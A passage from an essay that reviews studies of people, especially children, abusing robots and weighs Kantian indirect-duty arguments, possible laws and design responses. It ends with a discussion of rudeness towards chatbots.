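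Keijsers and colleagues take this as a sign that disapproving of abuse doesn't always mean refraining from it. They also point to a paradox: bullies want to humiliate their victims, so a robot must seem to have a mind before anyone can bully it, but the same mind should entitle it to better treatment. The interviews in the mall fit this paradox well. The experiment supports it less strongly, because choosing a condescending review is a very mild form of abuse. One such review said Vector was "not the brightest" but also called it adorable and really cute. People who were fond of the robot may have picked that review out of affection, which would also explain why those who most wanted to protect Vector were the ones who supposedly humiliated it.

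The descriptions may also have been too weak to change behaviour. In a pilot test, people who had read that the robot could think and feel rated its mental abilities at 2.64 on a five-point scale, while those who had read the other description rated them at 1.90. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, as is usual, even the first group doubted on average that the robot had a mind.

### Watching somebody else do it

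The most recent experiments measure how people react when they see others abuse a robot. For *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, published in October 2025, 201 adults each watched one online video of about 35 seconds. The videos showed a person tearing the legs off a spider-like robot, people kicking and pushing a plain two-legged robot, or people hitting, shoving and taunting a humanoid. Software analysed the participants' faces through their webcams as they watched, and afterwards they rated their feelings.

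| Average | Spider | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

People reported more anger about both more human-like robots than about the spider. The two-legged robot also made people more uneasy than the spider did. This fits the uncanny valley hypothesis, which holds that things that look almost human disturb people more than those that look clearly artificial or fully human. The unease did not make people care less about the abuse.

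The facial data are too weak to support the study's inference that an almost human robot provokes the strongest protective reaction. An average of 0.16 expressions per person means only about 32 in the whole experiment, and the large spread suggests that a few very expressive viewers produced most of them.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the videos differed in much more than the robot. Some viewers thought the spider's legs were being removed to test how well it could walk without them. In the other two videos, people laughed at the robot or taunted it. Those videos may have made viewers angrier because they showed people enjoying cruelty, and a video of somebody laughing while kicking a spider robot might have upset them just as much. A better comparison would have shown the same person doing the same thing to each robot.

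Even if human-likeness did cause the anger, that would not support the study's advice that designers give human-like features to robots likely to face abuse, such as those in public places. Robovie already had a head, eyes and arms, and most of the children who hit it agreed that it was human-like. Such features might make bystanders angrier, but that helps only if the bystanders are willing to step in.

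*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) apparently studies the same 201 people as the earlier paper, so its results don't count as a replication. It clarifies that the humanoid was a Unitree G1, which walks on two legs, although the earlier paper describes it in one place as four-legged. The new question was whether moral outlook matters, so the researchers split the participants by how much more weight they gave to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity.

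Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's human-likeness determines whether people extend moral concern to it, while people's moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. The claim about reasoning is based on written answers, since the statistical test showed no significant interaction between robot type and moral outlook. "Determines" is too strong, because some people who watched the spider lose its legs also felt bad for it, though one called this feeling irrational.

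The written answers show that many of the people who objected to the abuse did not think the robot could feel anything. Among those who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and who had seen one of the two more human-like robots, about 40% supported some form of legal protection. Their objections were mostly about the people in the video, and one of them asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"

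## Whether mistreating robots wrongs people, and what rules would follow

The viewer who asked whether someone who bullies a machine would bully a child was applying an old worry about cruelty to animals to robots. The best-known version comes from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who thought that people owe animals nothing directly but should treat them kindly for the sake of other people.

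### Kant's dog

In his *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant considers a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant argues that the man breaks no duty to the dog, which "cannot judge", but damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show towards other people. He reasons that animals behave in some ways like people. A dog's long service resembles a person's, so a master who keeps the dog until it dies practises the kindness he will need towards people, while "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kant calls duties to treat animals kindly indirect because people owe them to humanity.

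Kant had thin evidence that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. He cited a series of William Hogarth engravings in which a boy torments animals, grows up to run over a child with his cart, and finally commits murder. He also claimed that butchers and doctors did not sit on English juries because the sight of death had hardened them, which would mean that an honest trade can harden people as much as cruelty does. Kant accepted cruel experiments on animals because their aim was praiseworthy, but he rejected cruelty for sport. The same distinction would allow an engineer to kick a robot to test its balance, but not a child to kick one for fun.

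*A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) objects that, on Kant's view, ripping the head off a kitten is no worse in itself than ripping the head off a teddy bear. On that view, either act is wrong if it upsets somebody who cares about the kitten or the bear, and the only difference is that harming the kitten may make the culprit more violent towards people. This is a serious problem for Kant's account of animals, because the account ignores the kitten's pain, but it is much less of a problem for robots if they feel nothing.

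### The argument for robots

Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, applied Kant's reasoning to robot companions. The argument has three premises:

1. People respond to social robots as if they were alive.
2. How people treat lifelike things shapes how they treat other people.
3. People owe it to one another to guard against such harm.

It follows that people have a reason not to mistreat social robots, even if robots feel nothing.

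Flattery's more cautious version, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, concerns only people who *regularly* treat such robots badly. This restriction seems right, since a child who kicks a robot on one trip to the mall is hardly forming a habit. Brščić and colleagues did not follow the children after they left the mall, so their study is relevant to the first premise but cannot test the second.

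Good evidence supports the first premise. In Darling's best-known workshop, groups of people played for about 45 minutes with Pleos, small robot dinosaurs. When she told them to punish the robots, they resisted, and when she told them to destroy the robots, everyone refused. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) describes an experiment that recorded people's brain activity while they looked at pictures of human and robot hands in painful situations, such as a finger about to be cut by a knife. People responded empathically to both, but more strongly to the human hands.

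The premise that people respond to robots as if they were living things covers cruel responses too, so the children who hit Robovie don't contradict it. Most of them called the robot human-like, and people are sometimes cruel to things they know to be alive.

### Knowing that it is only a machine

The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object that comparing robots to animals ignores the obvious difference that animals suffer and robots don't. Flattery replies that Kant's conclusion depends on how people react to signs of suffering, not on the animal's suffering itself, and that a robot can produce those signs too.

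Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, gives a better version of the objection, based on what people believe. Somebody who kicks a yelping robot, unlike somebody who kicks a yelping dog, believes that it isn't in pain. Sweeney compares a social robot to a fictional character attached to a machine. People cry at films and laugh about it a few minutes later because they knew all along that nobody was hurt.

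Flattery answers that moral reactions often ignore such beliefs. Darling's participants did not think that a Pleo could feel, but still refused to harm it. If people keep suppressing this reaction, it may weaken, and it may then also be weaker when the victim is a person. People who feel for a robot and hit it anyway would be at the greatest risk, because those who feel nothing have no reaction to weaken.

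The interviews in the mall complicate both positions. Sweeney limits her case to present circumstances, in which people generally don't believe that robots feel pain. But about half of the children interviewed said that Robovie noticed the abuse or was even hurt by it. If they meant it, they were doing something closer to kicking a dog than to shooting a character in a video game. The researchers also concluded that these children did not empathise with the robot. If so, Flattery's mechanism had little empathy to act on. It better fits the child in the later anger experiment who felt sorry for the robot but put curiosity first.

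### Cruelty to animals and violence towards people

The second premise needs evidence that how someone treats robots changes how they treat people. Brščić and colleagues based their concern on research about animals. They cite work on childhood animal cruelty and violence between people, and a study of bullying and animal abuse among adolescents that emphasises the importance of witnessing such abuse. Flattery considers animals a better comparison than video games, because robots, like animals, have bodies. Darling points out that many US states' abuse-reporting laws recognise a connection between animal abuse and child abuse.

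Sweeney replies that correlation is not causation. A child from a violent home may hurt both the cat and a younger brother without either act causing the other. The reporting laws don't show whether one causes the other, because finding an injured dog can lead the authorities to a child in danger even if hurting the dog made nobody more violent.

Flattery concedes that an underlying trait, such as a lack of empathy, probably explains some cases. But he thinks that in others cruelty to animals helped cause later violence, and that even where a trait came first, acting on it may strengthen it. This is plausible and would justify keeping a violent child away from animals, but it does not show how many of the children in a mall have such a trait.

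The sociologist Arnold Arluke, whom the Osaka team cites, described animal abuse as "dirty play". If some cruelty to animals is play, that cruelty is weak evidence of a violent character. The children's main motives in the mall, enjoyment and curiosity, also seem more like play than malice. Cruelty to animals is still unacceptable when it is play, because the animal suffers whatever the child intends. With a robot that feels nothing, the only remaining question is how the game affects the child.

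### People who insult robots

Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, looked for a link between abuse of robots and abuse in general. They chose 40 Twitter users who had written to Bina48 or Sophia, two human-like robots with their own accounts. Half of the users had written something abusive, including insults and sexual, racist and violent remarks. The researchers then coded 50 other tweets by each user from around the same time.

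Those who had abused a robot were abusive in 15% of these tweets, compared with 3% for the others (p < .01). This suggests that people who insult robots often insult people too.

This is evidence of a shared cause at least as much as of spillover. Strait and colleagues suggest that the abusive users may have had antisocial personalities or been in a bad mood that week. They could have roughly tested for spillover, because they collected 25 tweets from before each message to the robot and 25 from after it. If insulting a robot makes people ruder, the later tweets should have been more abusive. But they reported only one rate of abuse for each user, combining both sets of tweets. Even a difference between the two sets would have been weak evidence, because a single tweet is very little robot abuse.

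Strait and colleagues cite the Osaka study as evidence that verbal abuse can escalate to kicking and punching, and that people tend to be unmoved by robots' pleas. They also draw from it an estimate that 8% of people physically abuse robots. This seems too high, because abuse of all kinds made up only about 10% of interactions on the patrols.

### What better evidence would look like

As of 2023, Flattery knew of no study that showed a causal link between mistreating robots and mistreating people. Sweeney cites one result that weighs against such a link. In a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, children did not appear to carry conversational techniques they had practised with an artificial agent into their general conversations with people. This is some evidence that children keep the two kinds of conversation separate, but conversational habits are very different from a willingness to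 hurt.

The dispute over violent video games shows how hard the question is to settle. The American Psychological Association found that such games are associated with more aggression and less empathy, while other studies found no such link. Nobody has established that the games cause serious violence. Flattery notes that no ethics board would let researchers give people weapons and an opportunity to assault somebody, so the lack of proof is unsurprising. Sweeney cites research finding that adolescents who play computer games, even violent ones, tend to be closer to their families and have better mental health. She treats this as evidence that the games help healthy development. But these findings are also correlations, and she should treat them with the same caution she applies to cruelty to animals.

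An experiment on robots could use a milder outcome than assault, such as whether a child teases or shoves another child in a later play session. It would have to be large. Suppose that 10% of children normally do this, and that abusing a robot raises the figure to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about this many children:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

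A study of 20 or 30 children could easily miss an effect that would matter a great deal across a society, so the lack of evidence for spillover is only weak evidence against it.

### Practice, sport and bad examples

Sweeney also considers whether robots could become a training ground for violence. She admits that kicking a robot is physically much closer to kicking a person than pressing a button on a games console. But she argues that it feels very different from kicking a person, because a robot has no soft flesh, sweat or blood, and the attacker doesn't believe it can be hurt. In her view, people have more to fear from someone who thoughtlessly kills an insect than from someone who needlessly damages a robot.

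She is probably right about kicking, which takes little training anyway. But children in the mall could learn how to join in when others are tormenting somebody who has asked them to stop, and that adults often don't intervene. These lessons would carry over to a playground more easily than any fighting technique.

For the same reason, Sweeney's comparison with boxing and rugby is only partly reassuring. She suggests that violent sports and games may do good because they confine aggression to a restricted setting and nobody gets hurt without consenting. A shopping mall has no referee or set end to play, and the children there made up the game as they went along. The robot may not count as a victim, but a six-year-old could not tell from the setting that different rules apply.

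The abuser's age may matter. In *Could social robots make us kinder or crueller to humans and animals?*, Coghlan, Vetere and colleagues (2019) examined both sides of the dispute, focusing on robot animals. They found some reason to think that social robots could affect people's virtue, especially through children's moral development and people's responses to real animals. Sweeney, whose paper does not cite the Osaka study, agrees that society may treat children differently because they are still developing. But she would leave the matter to parents, remarking that teaching a child to destroy teddy bears in sacrificial ceremonies is legal but isn't good parenting.

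### Bad character without bad consequences

Coeckelbergh tries to object to the mistreatment of robots without needing evidence that it leads people to harm others. He considers virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express and form, the strongest basis for this objection. On this view, repeated cruelty to a robot is a vice and damages the person's character, even if they never harm another person.

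This only partly solves the problem. The claim that repeated abuse makes a person's character worse is a prediction, so it needs evidence as much as the claim about spillover does. The argument is safer if it concerns the character that an act already shows. A child who believes that a robot is in pain and keeps hitting it for fun is showing something unattractive, even if the belief is false and the child grows up to be kind. The interviews in the mall support this argument better than they support any prediction about the children's future. The argument gives parents a good reason to say something, but it gives legislators very little reason to act, because the law does not usually punish people for an unattractive character.

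Other reasons for sparing a robot don't depend on spillover either. Breaking a care robot would hurt a patient who is attached to it. People working with a robot may need it to continue their work. And if people are seriously unsure whether a robot can feel, caution makes sense. The first two reasons are strong where they apply, but hardly any child in the mall had a relationship with Robovie or depended on its patrol.

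### From a reason to a law

The third premise, that people should guard against becoming worse to one another, is hard to reject, but it cannot justify banning everything that carries such a risk. Flattery points out that such a ban would rule out a third beer and stressful jobs such as policing. He also quotes Susan Leigh Anderson, who would require respectful treatment of robots if there were "any chance" that people would otherwise behave worse to each other. That standard is far too strict. It makes more sense to weigh the size of the risk against how much the rule restricts people. Being forbidden to hit somebody else's robot in public restricts people very little, so even weak evidence can justify a sign or a telling-off, while a criminal law needs much stronger evidence.

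Property law already forbids destroying other people's robots. Kant would have agreed, since he thought nobody should destroy things that others can still use. But a law against damage would not have covered the Osaka cases, because the violence left Robovie's hardware intact. Property law also lets owners smash their own robots. Flattery argues that a law based on the indirect argument would have to protect those robots too, as animal abuse laws protect a person's own dog.

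Darling explored limited protection for robot companions, modelled on animal abuse laws. The legal scholar Kamil Mamak is concerned more narrowly with the discomfort that public violence against robots causes, and thinks the law should not ban such violence in private. Their different reasons lead to different rules. A ban meant to spare the public from watching should not extend to homes, but the home matters more if the aim is to prevent a habit of mistreatment, because someone could mistreat the same robot there every day.

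Mamak's approach fits the mall case better, and Nishiwaki and colleagues share the concern that public abuse disturbs order. Sweeney accepts that the law may restrict some behaviour that harms nobody directly, such as public indecency, but thinks distaste alone does not justify a restriction. She also warns that robot rights would create obstacles for useful machines such as PARO, a robot seal that keeps dementia patients company. That is a fair objection to broad rights for robots, but a narrow ban on beating them in public would hardly keep nursing homes from using PARO.

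Neither kind of law would have had much effect in Osaka, because children aged five to nine are below the age of criminal responsibility in Japan and most of the abuse involved no serious violence. Such laws could apply to adults who wreck delivery robots, but property law usually covers those cases already.

### Building fewer lifelike robots

Flattery accepts most of the indirect argument and concludes that if lifelike robots put people at risk of becoming crueller, the simplest precaution is to build fewer of them. He proposes that, other things being equal, designers should minimise the appearance of sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain). Showing people that a robot is a machine, for instance through a transparent panel, would not be enough, because people react to its behaviour even when they know what it is. He allows exceptions where a lifelike robot does enough good,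 as in some kinds of health care.

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* gives the opposite advice, recommending human-like features for robots that are likely to face abuse. Flattery's advice is better for a patrol robot, which has no obvious need for a face or arms. If the indirect argument is right, hitting Robovie was a moral risk because the robot had human-like features. Children might still kick a plainer machine, but that would have less to do with how they treat each other.

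Coghlan and colleagues report that the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for developing AI, also places the obligation on technology: new technologies should not encourage cruelty to robots that look and act like humans or animals. This principle could count against a robot that reacts to kicks in an entertaining way, even if its designers meant the reaction to discourage kicking.

### Parents as enforcers

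The most effective norm in the mall was probably the ordinary one that parents enforce with their children. Abuse was much rarer when a parent was present, and the planner could send the robot towards parents. According to The Journal, an Irish news site, the robot treated anyone shorter than 4 feet 6 inches as a child and fled towards taller people when too few of them were nearby.

Relying on parents has clear advantages over a law. A parent can tell a curious child from a cruel one, respond within seconds, and explain why the behaviour is wrong. But the parents in the mall had not agreed to supervise a robot, and a company that relies on them is getting free labour from its customers. The approach also fails when the abusers are adults, as The Journal notes in discussing hitchBOT. A mall that wants a robot could reasonably ask its own staff to step in.

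### Systems without bodies

Nyholm and colleagues extend the idea of anthropomorphism to chatbots, which have no face or limbs but talk like humans. They mention Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who publicly claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. The first premise can therefore hold for some systems without bodies. People often abuse such systems too. Strait and colleagues cite studies in which between 10% and more than 40% of people's comments to artificial agents were abusive, and in their own study people communicated with robots only through text.

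The second premise is harder to extend to chatbots. Flattery expects a robot's physical presence to provoke stronger reactions than a character on a screen, so a chatbot's abuser would have less of a reaction to suppress. The animal research is also less relevant, because a chatbot can't be physically attacked. But people type insults to chatbots and to each other in much the same way, often on the same device. Someone may also talk to a chatbot every day, whereas most children meet a mall robot only occasionally. If spillover from AI systems exists, habits of speech are a sensible place to look for it. The result that Sweeney cites suggests that children may keep such habits separate, so for now the indirect argument supports teaching children to be polite to chatbots more than it supports punishing people who are rude to them.
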